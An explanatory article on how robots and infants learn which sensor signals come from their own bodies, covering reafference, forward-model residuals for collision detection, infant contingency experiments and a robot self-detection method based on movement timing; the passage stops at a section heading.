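# How Robots and Other Embodied Agents Learn Which Sensor Signals Come from Their Own Bodies

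## What it means to know which signals are one's own

An embodied agent is an animal or a machine that senses and acts through a body. Its sensors respond to that body as well as to the surroundings. For example, turning the head moves the whole scene across the eyes, microphones pick up the noise of nearby motors, and one hand can press on the other. Self-other distinction is the task of deciding which perceived bodies, body parts and events belong to the agent. Physiologists have studied how animals do this since at least 1950. Roboticists have adopted much of their vocabulary, partly because a machine that works among people has to detect when it bumps into someone.

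When a sensor in a robot arm's elbow registers a rise in torque, or turning force, the cause may be the weight of the forearm, the robot's other arm pressing against it, the edge of a table, or a person's hand. In all four cases the sensor delivers a single number. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017), a survey of how robots detect contact, gives the standard equation of motion for an arm, which combines gravity, inertia, friction, motor effort and outside contact in one balance at each joint. If the equation describes only one arm, a push from the robot's other arm looks the same as a push from a stranger, even though the robot as a whole produced it.

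### Signals with and without a label

For some signals, the wiring partly determines whether they come from the robot's own body. A joint encoder, for example, always measures the angle of the same joint. But a camera pixel may show the robot's gripper at one moment and a coffee cup at the next. Most sensors fall somewhere between these two.

| Signal | What the wiring settles | What stays open |
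|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | Which joint moved, and how far | Whether a motor or an outside push moved it |
| Joint torque | Which joint carries the load | Whether weight, motion, friction or contact produced the load |
| Skin contact | Which patch of skin something pressed | Whether the robot's own hand, an object or a person pressed it |
| Sound | Which microphone picked it up | Whether the robot's motors or something else made it |
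| Camera pixels | Where in the image the light fell | Which pixels show the robot's body |

Even the encoder's signal shows only that the robot's body moved, not that the robot caused the movement. If a person bends the arm, the encoder correctly measures a movement the robot did not make. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, make the same point about animals, arguing that whether a signal is self-caused depends on the occasion rather than the sensor. Many jellyfish, for example, have small gravity organs that respond to the body's tilt in the same way whether the animal's own swimming or a passing wave caused it.

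Proprioception is the sensing of the body's own posture, movement and effort. A robot's proprioceptive signals are mainly joint angles, joint torques and readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The robot can learn a good deal about where its limbs are from these signals, but it needs a further step to find out why they are there.

### Comparing the measured signal with a predicted one

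That step usually starts from the motor command, the signal that tells a motor or muscle what to do. An efference copy is an internal copy of the motor command, which the agent uses to predict what its senses should report next. The prediction itself comes from a forward model, a function that takes the body's current state and the motor command and returns the expected sensor readings. Engineers can program a forward model from the robot's design drawings, or the robot can learn one, for instance through motor babbling: random movement made in order to find out how commands change sensor readings. What remains after subtraction is the residual:

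residual = measured signal − predicted signal

Suppose the forward model uses the arm's current posture and motion to predict a torque of 12 newton-metres at the elbow, and the sensor measures 15. If the prediction is good, the arm accounts for 12 newton-metres, and the residual of 3 has some other source. The model predicts the effects of a motionless arm's weight as well as those of movement, because it uses the state of the body and not just the command.

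A residual can reveal events that are hard to see in the raw readings. De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, present a simulation of a two-joint arm whose motors cut out for several seconds at a time. The plotted joint angles show no clear sign of these faults, but the residuals match the missing torque almost exactly.

The same subtraction works for sight and sound. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) describes a humanoid robot that Lang, Schillaci and Hafner trained to predict how its own movements would look. The robot kept objects in view that its arm had covered by removing the predicted image of the arm. The overview also describes a robot that predicted and suppressed its own motor noise (ego-noise). This worked less well when the robot stood still and listened to a simulated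 moving robot, because the noise didn't match its own joint and motor signals.

Subtracting self-caused signals is one of several ways to handle them. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) models a simple robot whose light sensor reading is the sum of outside light and interference from the robot's own motors. It argues that such a robot can sometimes do its task without predicting the interference, by moving in ways that make it harmless. Self-caused signals can also be useful. African mormyrid fish emit weak electric pulses and sense nearby objects by how the objects distort these pulses. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains that a fish needs its own pulse for this, but that the pulse is noise when the fish is trying to detect other fish.

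### The reafference principle

*Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) introduced the division of sensory signals by their cause. A self-caused signal, which the paper called reafference, is a change in a sensor reading produced by the agent's own movement. An externally caused signal, or exafference, is a change produced by anything else. Fukutomi and Carlson point out that receptors cannot tell the two apart, so the nervous system has to do so at a later stage of processing.

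Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known example is a reflex that steadies a fly's view. When the surroundings drift to the right, the fly turns right to follow them. When the fly turns left of its own accord, the surroundings also drift to the right across its eyes, yet the reflex does not pull it back. The reflex might switch off during voluntary movement, but von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed instead that the fly's nervous system subtracts the drift that the turn should produce.

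To decide between these, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which swapped left and right in its view. The fly then circled without stopping, in whichever direction it had first set off. If the reflex merely switched off, the fly should have turned normally. The circling can be explained by the residual, which is the measured drift minus the predicted drift. If rightward drift is +v, a normal fly turning left predicts +v and measures +v, so the residual is zero. The fly with the rotated head still predicts +v but measures −v, which leaves a residual of −2v. The reflex responds as if the world were moving left, so the fly turns further left, which produces the same error again. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* reports that the same flies moved about fairly normally in darkness, which makes injury an unlikely cause.

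The experiment rules out a simple off-switch, but it does not prove that the fly holds a copy of its command. Mittelstaedt pointed out a year later that the behaviour did not require one, because rotating the head reverses the sign of the visual feedback, and reversed feedback is enough to keep the fly turning. Better evidence required recordings inside the brain. In *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, Fischer and Schnell (2022) recorded from motion-sensitive neurons in fruit flies flying on a tether. During spontaneous turns away from the recorded side, six of thirteen cells showed the kind of inhibition that would cancel the expected drift. Five showed no change and two shifted the opposite way. The fly therefore seems to have an efference copy, though it reaches only some of the motion-sensitive neurons.

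(Terms vary in this literature. The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry, who found similar circling in fish with a rotated eye, wrote of "corollary discharge". Fukutomi and Carlson use that phrase for any movement-related signal that influences sensory processing, and keep "efference copy" for the kind that subtracts.)

### Why one's own touch feels weaker

In people, the clearest everyday evidence of this comparison comes from touch. When people tap one hand with the other, the tap feels weaker than an identical tap from a machine, and hardly anyone can tickle themselves. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the touch from the motor command and weakens any sensation that matches the prediction.

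The match depends on timing. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, had thirty people tap a sensor with the right index finger while a motor delivered the resulting tap to the left one. After 500 taps with no added delay, an immediate tap felt weaker than the same tap felt at rest, but a tap that came 100 milliseconds late did not. The same people also made 500 taps that were all delivered 100 milliseconds late, with the order of the conditions randomised. After the delayed taps, immediate taps felt stronger and late taps felt weaker than they did after the undelayed ones, so people had begun to relearn when their own touch should arrive. In a separate experiment, late taps had already begun to feel weaker after 50 trials.

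The evidence supports a shift but not a complete reversal. After the delayed taps, neither the immediate nor the late tap differed clearly from touch at rest (p = 0.070 and p = 0.057). The effect on tickling was also modest. People picked the delayed stroke as the more ticklish one 73% of the time after practice without an added delay and 65% of the time after practice with one. The brain keeps re-estimating the contingency between an action and its effect (a reliable relation, usually at a characteristic delay), and a robot's forward model needs to do the same because cameras and networks add delays.

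Researchers have disputed whether prediction weakens touch. Some argue that prediction sharpens expected sensations, and that self-touch feels weak only because both hands feel something at once. Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. When a finger's approach triggered the tap on the other hand without touching anything, the tap felt neither stronger nor weaker than it did at rest. They traced the earlier reports of enhancement to the comparison condition, in which people had to hold back a planned movement, because holding back dulled touch by itself. Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024), in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*, found that touch on the resting hand fades as the other hand approaches, is faintest at contact and recovers within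 300 milliseconds. The fading disappeared when people made similar movements without expecting to touch themselves.

Self-produced sensations are not always weakened. A virtual-reality experiment, *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, found the weakening for sounds but not for touch, and *Perceptual Sensitivity to Tactile Stimuli Is Enhanced* reports that people detected fainter touches when they controlled the intensity. Weakened sensation is therefore good evidence of prediction in natural self-touch but a poor general test of whether a signal is one's own.

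### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Writers on robots and infants often use "self-recognition" for several abilities that can come apart.

An agent detects its own movement by picking out the sensor changes that follow its motor commands, such as a patch of pixels that starts and stops moving with its arm. Recognising its own appearance means knowing what its body looks like, even in a still photograph. Because two robots of the same model look alike, a robot has to use movement rather than appearance to tell which one is itself.

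Owning a body part means treating it as belonging to one's body, whether or not one is moving it. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues (2010), in *Body Schema in Robotics*, illustrate this with the rubber hand illusion. A person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling matching strokes on their own hidden hand, and soon the rubber hand seems to be theirs. The match between sight and touch is enough to produce the illusion, even though the person makes no movement and so has no motor command to compare with what they see and feel.

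*Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) defines agency as the sense of being the one who generates an action. Agency and ownership can occur separately. A robot that presses a switch causes a lamp to light, but the lamp is not part of its body. If a person guides the robot's arm, the arm is still the robot's own, even though the robot is not causing the motion. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the senses disturbs ownership, while a mismatch between command and sensation disturbs agency. They add that ownership and agency are hard to separate in practice and that knowledge of the context affects both.

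As defined here, none of these four abilities implies consciousness. Hoffmann and colleagues say they mean agency in a functional sense, and Jékely and colleagues apply their notion of a "body-self" to animals without brains. Some authors argue that efference copies help produce consciousness, but an agent computes a residual by the same subtraction whether or not they are right.

### Two errors, and what a residual cannot settle

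An agent can misclassify its sensor signals in two ways. In an own-as-outside error, it treats part of its body, or an effect of its own action, as something in the outside world. For example, a household robot might see its own gripper swing into view, mark it as an obstacle and stop. In an outside-as-own error, the agent treats an outside object, body or event as part of itself or as its own doing. For example, when someone leans on a robot's arm, the control software might attribute the extra load to stiff joints and push harder.

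When a robot detects collisions by monitoring its residual, a higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms caused by small errors in the robot's model of its own weight and friction, but it also makes the robot more likely to mistake light contacts for the arm's normal effort. Haddadin and colleagues call choosing this threshold a major practical problem.

A better threshold would still not identify what caused the residual. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), on legged robots, treats any deviation from the predicted momentum as direct evidence of an outside force. This works if the prediction is right, but a residual also grows when the body has changed (a bent link, a failing motor) or when the forward model was wrong from the start. Researchers have used the same method to detect causes both inside and outside the robot. De Luca and Mattone (2003),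 in *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta*, developed the momentum residual to find broken motors. Collision detection came from treating a collision as if it were a motor fault, and De Luca's slides use the same calculation to estimate joint friction so that the controller can cancel it.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, write the ambiguity out for a four-legged robot. Their residual is a sum:

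residual = contact load + other outside torque + body-model error + motor error

The body-model error is large by design, because Yang and colleagues model the robot's trunk as if it were fixed in place. A heavier payload and a shove from the side both affect the residual in the same two ways, by changing the load on the legs and the size of the model's error. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate these terms. They feed the total to the walking controller, which learns to respond to it. That may be enough to keep a robot on its feet, but it would not be enough for a robot that had to decide whether it had hit someone.

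Separating the causes takes more information or more assumptions. According to De Luca, at most n simultaneous faults can be told apart in a mechanism with n independent ways of moving. Four possible faults on his two-joint arm, two in the motors and two in a force sensor, therefore cannot be told apart unless only one occurs at a time. In *Detection and isolation of actuator faults and collisions*, Gaz, Cristofaro and De Luca designed residuals that distinguish motor faults from collisions on a two-link arm with a flexible forearm, and tested them in simulation. Haddadin and colleagues note that a contact can be detected, located and measured without knowledge of the situation, but that judging whether it was accidental or intended requires such knowledge. For the arm with 3 unexplained newton-metres at its elbow, that knowledge might come from a camera, touch-sensitive skin, or repeating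 the movement with nobody nearby.

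## How infants come to tell their own bodies from the world

Engineers can give a robot a description of its own arm, but a baby has only what its nervous system provides at birth and what it learns by moving, touching and looking. Some early psychologists assumed that newborns could not tell their bodies from their surroundings at all. According to DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues (2018), in *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment*, many researchers now think that a sense of the body begins to form in the womb. They still disagree about how much of it is present at birth. Babies cannot report what they feel, so the evidence comes from reflexes, how much a baby moves, brain recordings and, most often, how long it looks at one picture rather than another.

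### A touch on the cheek

When something touches a newborn's cheek, the baby tends to turn towards it with an open mouth, a reflex called rooting that helps it find the breast. Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, compared how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when an experimenter's finger did. The newborns rooted more to the finger, while the four-week-olds rooted more to their own hands. Rochat and Hespos concluded that babies have an innate ability to tell their own touch from someone else's, and that learning and new goals change how they express it.

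That conclusion rests on only five newborns. The two kinds of touch also differ in two ways. A baby who touches its own cheek feels the contact in both its hand and its cheek, and has a motor command it could use to predict the contact. Neither is true when someone else's finger touches the cheek, so the babies could have been responding to either difference.

A recent experiment with premature babies partly separates double touch from the baby's own movement. In *The Emergence of Self-Awareness in Preterm Infants*, Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026) tested 27 babies in a hospital in Grenoble. In one session, a paediatrician touched the corner of the baby's mouth with a finger. In the other, the paediatrician guided the baby's own hand there, so the baby felt the touch on both hand and mouth but made little of the movement itself. The team expected more rooting to the finger, as in the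 1997 newborns. Instead, the babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues, with or without a head turn, during 36% of the observed time when their own hand touched them and 25% when the finger did. Full rooting towards the touch showed no clear difference.

Touraton and colleagues compare this with the four-week-olds in the 1997 study, because their babies were also about four weeks past birth on average. However, age since birth did not predict the response. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests. That value fits a one-sided test, but the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The team had also enlarged the sample after the first 19 babies gave a borderline result, and the study was not blinded. At best, the study shows that premature babies respond differently to double and single touch, and it does not replicate the newborn result.

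In *Body Perception in Newborns*, Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013) used an experiment that did not depend on the baby's own movement. They stroked the cheeks of forty newborns, aged 12 to 103 hours, with a paintbrush while each baby watched a video of a brush stroking another infant's cheek. In one 90-second trial the seen and felt strokes coincided, and in the other they were five seconds apart. The twenty babies who saw the face upright looked for an average of 55 seconds when the strokes coincided and 39 when they did not. The other twenty saw the same video upside down and showed no clear preference (41 and 46 seconds). In a later experiment, another twenty newborns preferred simultaneous strokes on the matching part of the face to simultaneous strokes elsewhere.

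Filippetti and colleagues treat the upright face as related to the baby's own body, though they say they don't know whether the babies took the face for their own. A simpler possibility is that newborns find it easier to follow what happens on an upright face, since they respond differently to upright and inverted faces in general. A five-second mismatch is also far longer than the tenth of a second that matters when adults tap their own hands. The newborn result therefore shows that babies can link sight and touch within days of birth, but reveals little about how precisely they match the two in time.

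### Legs on a screen

When a baby kicks, it feels the kick through proprioception and can often see it too. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, tested whether babies match the two. Each baby sat for four minutes in front of two screens. One showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed legs that moved independently of the baby's. All the babies wore the same yellow booties. In three of the four experiments, a large bib hid the baby's real legs so the baby could not compare them with the screen by eye.

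| Babies | Picture beside the live legs | Real legs visible? | Share of looking at the picture that was not live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 five-month-olds | Another baby's legs | Yes | 65% |
| 20 five-month-olds | Another baby's legs | No | 66% |
| 20 five-month-olds | Recording of the baby's own legs | No | 69% |
| 29 three-month-olds | Another baby's legs | No | 47% |

The third experiment is the most informative, because both screens showed the same legs in the same clothes. Only the match with the baby's felt movement set them apart, and 18 of the 20 babies looked longer at the recording. (These babies had already watched their legs live for four minutes while the camera recorded them, so they may have been bored with the live picture. But they would still have had to tell which picture was live.)

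The three-month-olds were at chance as a group, but few looked evenly at the two screens. Fourteen strongly favoured their own legs, twelve strongly favoured the other baby's, and three had no strong preference. Bahrick and Watson suggest that babies of this age are shifting their interest from themselves to other people. They also mention that some babies may just have preferred the left or right screen.

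Their explanation of the shift rests on an earlier proposal of Watson's about contingency. A baby's view of its own leg follows the felt movement perfectly, every time. A mother's smile often follows the baby's smile, but not always, and in her own way. Perfect contingency could therefore mark the self and imperfect contingency other people. (Watson also devised two indices of how closely an action and an event go together, which roboticists later used.)

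By three months, babies notice the direction of a seen movement as well as its timing, which gives them another cue to what belongs to their own bodies. In *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements*, Rochat and Morgan (1995) showed sixty infants, some aged three months and others four to five months, two live views of their own legs. Both views matched the timing of the baby's movements, but one reversed left and right, so a kick to the left appeared as a kick to the right. Both age groups looked longer at the reversed view and kicked more while watching it.

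Shape also seems to help, since babies of three to five months no longer distinguished the normal from the reversed view when experimenters hid the overall form of the legs. Slightly older babies need less visual detail. Five- and seven-month-olds could match the movement they felt to a display of only points of light when the points marked the joints and the display kept the baby's own viewpoint. Neither age group could do this when the points lay off the joints and the display took an onlooker's viewpoint.

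### A kick that moves a toy

Other experiments give babies control over something outside the body. In the mobile experiment, which dates from 1969, a ribbon connects the baby's ankle or wrist to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moves when the limb does. If the baby starts moving that limb more, it may have discovered the connection. But the sight of a moving mobile can also excite babies and make them move more, so a good experiment needs a comparison group that sees the mobile move just as much without controlling it.

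The most precise mobile experiments test whether a baby moves only the limb that moves the mobile. *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants* (Jacquey, Popescu and colleagues, 2019) describes a Japanese experiment by Watanabe and Taga in which one arm was tied to the mobile. Two-month-olds came to move all four limbs more, three-month-olds both arms, and four-month-olds only the connected arm. This fits a "global-to-local" account, in which babies begin with the whole body and gradually single out its parts. But two other laboratories that tested three-month-olds' legs found a difference only in speed, or none at all.

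Jacquey and colleagues tested 104 infants aged four, six and eight months, each wearing motion sensors on both wrists. In one group, moving one arm moved a smiling cartoon face around a screen. A comparison group saw similar movements that they did not control. Both groups became more active over four minutes, but the babies who controlled the face did so faster (p = 0.043). They also moved the connected arm more than the other one (p = 0.028), while the comparison group used both arms equally. The difference between the arms did not grow with age, contrary to the prediction of the global-to-local account.

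The videos suggest one reason. The sensor responded to very small accelerations, so almost any vigorous movement could shake the connected arm enough to move the face. Sixteen babies, fourteen of them six or eight months old, settled on another action, such as kicking, swinging the head or vocalising, and repeated it while watching for the result. They had found that they could make the face move but had not worked out which part of their body moved it.

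The effect is also hard to obtain in a laboratory. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 5% of babies dropped out of home experiments, but some laboratory studies lost up to 74% because babies cried, sucked their fingers or got drowsy. Results from the minority who remain may not hold for babies in general.

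Popescu and colleagues then changed the task by putting lights and sounds on the baby's wrists instead of on a distant screen, making them switch fully on or off, and requiring a sharp arm movement to trigger them. Among 37 six-month-olds, those who controlled the lights and sounds moved their arms about 50% more than the comparison group, and the gap was clear by the second minute. They also moved the connected arm about 25% more than the other. This is better evidence than the cartoon face, but the team changed several things at once, so nobody knows which helped. They also had to discard data from another 23 babies, 14 of them because of crying or fussing.

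The experiments measure something closer to agency than to ownership, since none of these babies needed to think that the mobile or the cartoon face was part of its own body.

### Finding the place of a touch

A baby who knows where its limbs are should be able to move a limb when something touches it, or reach for the spot that was touched. This ability develops slowly, although by two months touches on different parts of the body already produce brain responses laid out much as they are in adults.

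Babies react to touch before they reliably respond with the body part that was touched. *Higher tactile sensitivity in preterm infants at term-equivalent age* reports that 18 of 29 babies, tested at about the age of a normal birth, reacted to a light touch on the hand, but 14 of those 18 moved some other part of the body. Jacquey and colleagues describe a study that placed a small buzzer on one hand or foot of babies followed from three to six months. At three months the babies squirmed all over, and by five to six months they moved the buzzing limb. DiMercurio and colleagues report that three-month-olds did not manage to reach for buzzers on their arms, hands, legs or feet.

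Lack of practice does not explain the delay. DiMercurio and colleagues filmed four babies every week from about three weeks of age until they could hold up their heads. In five minutes, a baby might touch its body or the floor up to 200 times, in as many as 18 different areas.

Infants can also start making new errors as they learn to locate touches. *A conceptual framework on body representations and their relevance for mental disorders* describes an experiment in which four-month-olds located a touch on their feet equally well whether their feet were crossed or not. Six-month-olds did worse with crossed feet, as sighted adults do. By then they had apparently begun to locate touches in the space around them, where the left foot is usually on the left.

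A similar change appears in brain recordings. Yang, Ganea and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical signatures of visual body representation develop in human infancy*, showed babies a flickering video of a brushed metal tube stroking a hand and measured how strongly the visual part of the brain followed the flicker. When an experimenter stroked the baby's own hand in time with the video, the response rose by about 30% in fourteen eight-month-olds but did not change in fourteen four-month-olds. In further experiments, the response did not rise when the hand on the screen was upside down or the video did not show a body. The experiment compared touch with no touch, so it does not isolate the effect of timing, but it suggests that the brain's link between touch and the sight of a hand becomes more selective during the first year.

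Knowledge of the body as an object comes later still. Children begin to point to body parts in the first half of the second year, and most do not recognise their own features until about 18 months. The psychologist Celia Brownell and her colleagues found that toddlers still misjudge their own size, for instance by trying on dolls' clothes. By that age they have been distinguishing their own movements from other people's for a year or more. In *Intermodal origins of self-perception*, Bahrick therefore treats the match between seen and felt movement and the recognition of one's appearance as two kinds of self-knowledge, each with its own source of information.

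### Why looking longer does not mean "that is me"

A baby that reliably looks longer at one of two pictures can tell them apart, but the direction of the preference is much harder to interpret. Newborns looked longer at the touch that matched what they felt, while five-month-olds looked longer at the legs that did not match their own. Researchers have read both results as early signs of self-perception. They can explain the change by saying that babies first seek out perfect matches and later find them dull, but they usually come up with such explanations after seeing which way the preference went.

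A device with no notion of a self would pass Bahrick and Watson's test if it simply compared two signals and turned towards whichever screen matched worse. Bahrick and Watson acknowledge this problem. Their experiments cannot show whether the babies detected the match without taking it as information about themselves, or whether detecting it already amounts to perceiving the self.

A preference for matching touch does not single out an infant's own body, because infants can also show it when watching their mother's face. In *Self or (M)other?*, Maister, Hodossy and colleagues (2020) stroked the cheeks of 21 infants aged six to eight months while the infants watched two videos of a woman's face, one in time with the strokes and one three seconds out of sync. The infants preferred the matching video when the woman was their mother, but not when she was a stranger. Maister and colleagues interpret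 this as overlap between the baby's sense of its own body and of its mother's, but it could also mean that babies follow a familiar face more closely.

Brain imaging has not settled the question. In *Neural Mechanisms of Body Awareness in Infants*, Filippetti, Lloyd-Fox and colleagues (2014) showed seventeen five-month-olds video of their own faces, either live or delayed by three seconds. The live video seemed to activate regions that respond in adults during illusions of body ownership, but none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of places measured. Some did in a second experiment, which tested eleven babies and added strokes on the cheek. Even a solid result would be inconclusive, because those regions also respond to other people's movements.

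### How much is there at birth?

In *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* (2019), Philippe Rochat argues that newborns already experience the body as one thing among others, and that they could not otherwise learn as fast as they do. He points to the rooting and paintbrush experiments, and to babies a few weeks old who pull their heads back from a shape that seems about to hit them. He also cites fetuses that open their mouths before their hands arrive, which suggests that they anticipate the contact.

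Researchers who stress learning put more weight on contingencies, and think a baby learns what belongs to its body by noticing which sensations occur together and which follow its movements. Jacquey and colleagues prefer the term "body know-how", meaning a collection of practical skills that may not require an inner picture of the body. The slow progress with buzzers and the late change in brain responses to a stroked hand fit this view well. DiMercurio and colleagues warn that the mouth may be a special case, so a baby that can bring its hand to its mouth may not know where its knee is.

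Evidence from newborns cannot fully separate innate abilities from learned ones, because experience begins before birth. Fetuses touch their faces and bodies for months, and each touch links a movement to sensations in two places. An ability present on the first day may therefore be innate, learned in the womb, or both.

The two positions are also closer than they first appear. Rochat describes the newborn's body schema as rudimentary, centred on sensitive regions such as the mouth and fingers, and open to recalibration. Most of his opponents would accept that babies start with reflexes and an orderly map of touch in the brain. The two sides still disagree about whether this starting point counts as a self and whether learning depends on it. The evidence supports a limited early organisation that experience greatly refines. Rochat also makes the stronger claim that development would be impossible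 without an initial sense of unity, but he supports it mostly by pointing out how hard it is to imagine the alternative.

### What a robot builder can take from this

Rochat suggests that designers of learning machines could benefit from knowing how newborns start out. *Learning Body Models*, a line of work on humanoid robots, similarly combines infant experiments with models on robots to find out which features of the human body model are worth copying.

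A robot could combine timing, spatial agreement and shape to find its arm in a camera image. It could first keep only the patches that move when it sends a motor command, then discard those that move in the wrong direction, and finally test whether the remainder has a plausible shape. The infant evidence supports using all three cues, but it does not show that babies apply them in this order. The newborns in the paintbrush experiment responded to matching touch only on an upright face, so shape mattered within days of birth.

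Judging from the mobile experiments, sharp, distinctive movements probably make a contingency easier to find than small continuous ones. A robot should also move its joints separately to learn which of them caused an effect. Otherwise it may attribute the effect to the wrong joint, like the babies who kicked to move a cartoon face that was connected to an arm.

The ages and delays reported in infant studies do not carry over to robots. Many of the experiments used delays of three to five seconds, which are far too coarse for setting a robot's timing tolerance. A robot can also start with joint sensors and design drawings, and nothing in the infant research suggests that it would do better to discard them and learn from scratch. A close match in timing also does not prove that something belongs to the body. A toy tied to a baby's wrist moves when the arm moves, often in the same direction.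 A robot that relied only on timing and direction could easily make an outside-as-own error and count an object attached in the same way as part of its arm.

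## Finding the body by moving and timing the result

A robot with no description of its own body can look for its body by moving, as babies may do. It sends a command to its motors, then checks which parts of the camera image start to move at the expected moment.

Michel, Gold and Scassellati built an early robotic version of this method in 2004. As Stoytchev reports in *Self-detection in robots* (2011), their robot identified its own moving arm, and the reflection of its hand in a mirror, because both moved about half a second after the command. Unlike Stoytchev's method, theirs kept no record of which things the robot had identified, so the robot could recognise its arm only while the arm was moving.

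### Learning the delay

Stoytchev worked with an industrial arm that carried six coloured markers, and put a camera on a tripod in front of it. Only the shoulder, elbow and wrist could move. The robot learned its delay in five steps:

1. The robot babbles. For each command, it picks at random which of the three joints to move and how far to move them.
2. The software notes the time of each command.
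3. The software checks the position of every marker 30 times a second. A marker counts as moving if it has shifted by more than 1.5 pixels in the last tenth of a second. Smoothing over five frames removes brief flickers.
4. Whenever a marker starts to move, the software subtracts the time of the latest command and adds the resulting delay to a histogram. Each bar of the histogram covers a thirtieth of a second.
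5. The software discards all bars less than half as tall as the tallest one and averages the delays that remain.

The robot's own movements pile up at one delay, while unrelated movements spread out over the whole histogram and mostly disappear in the fifth step. Each run lasted for 500 commands, or about 45 minutes. (Stoytchev chose this length so that the images would fit on one DVD.)

| What the camera saw | Estimated delay in seconds |
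|---|---|
| The robot alone, first run | 1.029 |
| The robot alone, second run | 1.045 |
| The robot and six markers on the wall | 1.036 |
| The robot and a second robot that moved independently | 1.029 |
| The robot and a second robot that copied it 0.66 seconds later | 1.364 |

The delay was consistent, though the arm's slow controller made it long. The wall markers seemed to move when the arm passed in front of them, but this made no real difference, and neither did the independent robot. Stoytchev had only one robot and created the second by pasting flipped footage from another run into the picture.

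The copying robot did distort the estimate. It produced a second peak at about 1.7 seconds, which was tall enough to remain after the fifth step, so the average fell between the two peaks, at a delay when hardly anything moved. If the robot accepted delays within 25% of this average, as it does in the next stage, its window would run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds. Its own typical delay and the copier's would lie at opposite edges of this window, so the robot would miss many of its own movements and accept many of the copier's.

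Stoytchev notes that picking the earlier peak would be an easy fix, but leaves the method unchanged because animals that learn two delays also settle on the average, and no independent robot would copy another for 45 minutes. That is reasonable for independent robots, but delayed video of the robot on a screen would produce the same two peaks, as would a second arm that received the same commands a little later.

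### Counting matches in both directions

Once the robot knows its delay, it can classify each marker as "self" or "other". One well-timed movement could be a coincidence, so Stoytchev assesses each marker over many commands, using Watson's two indices of contingency. Watson's chapter *Detection of self* (1994) is about a simple, perceptual kind of self-detection that separates self from nonself, at least for the moment, and requires no concept of oneself. In *Contingency and Its 2 Indexes Within Conditional-Probability Analysis* (1997), Watson argued that conditional probabilities detect a contingency better than correlation or closeness in time, partly because they provide two measures.

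Stoytchev counts a movement as contingent if it starts between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after the latest command, which is 25% either side of 1.035 seconds. The indices for each marker are then:

necessity index = contingent movements ÷ motor commands

sufficiency index = contingent movements ÷ all observed movements of that marker

Suppose the robot issues 100 commands. A marker on its gripper starts moving 100 times, 95 of them inside the window, so both indices are 0.95. A loose cable that swings with the arm and in draughts might start moving 400 times, 90 of them inside the window. Its necessity index is 0.90, but its sufficiency index is only 0.23. The robot rejects the cable because it classifies a marker as "self" only if both indices exceed 0.75.

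Stoytchev uses the names of the two indices inconsistently. A cause is usually called sufficient when its effect always follows it, and *Consilience in Causation* defines the term this way. By that definition, the sufficiency index should be the share of commands followed by movement. Stoytchev's introduction to the method and conclusion follow this definition, but the formulas and results swap the two names. The figures here follow the formulas. The swap doesn't affect the classification because a marker has to pass both tests.

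The first results showed a problem with the necessity index. The markers on the shoulder failed the test, although they were part of the robot. Three joints can move in seven combinations, and only four of these include the shoulder, so the shoulder markers stayed still after about three commands in seven. Stoytchev therefore calculated the necessity index separately for each combination and used the highest value. (This also gives unrelated markers seven chances to score well by luck, though none came close to passing.)

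| Scene | Lowest index of any marker on the robot | Highest index of any other marker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second robot | 0.905 | 0.226 |
| Markers on the wall | 0.840 | 0.185 |
| Copying second robot | 0.905 | 0.059 |

The robot classified every marker correctly in all three scenes. Stoytchev chose the threshold of 0.75 by trial, but any value between 0.23 and 0.83 would have given the same results. The sufficiency indices for the independent robot's markers were between 0.10 and 0.12, which is about what would be expected by chance. The window is roughly half a second wide and commands come about five seconds apart, so an unrelated movement should fall inside it about 10% of the time.

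The copying robot had distorted the estimate of the delay, but it was now the easiest to rule out as part of the body because its movements nearly always came too late. For this test, however, Stoytchev gave the learning robot the correct delay of 1.035 seconds instead of the 1.364 seconds it would have learned with the copying robot present. A robot should therefore learn its delay before it encounters anything that copies its movements.

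In a final test, Stoytchev placed a television in view that showed the arm live from a second camera. Three of the six markers on the screen failed at first because the arm kept moving out of the second camera's picture. Stoytchev then set the software to ignore any command after which a marker was visible less than 80% of the time, and five markers passed. The yellow marker reached a sufficiency index of only 0.64 because its colour was hard to distinguish from the wall on the screen.

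### Three explanations for a moving object

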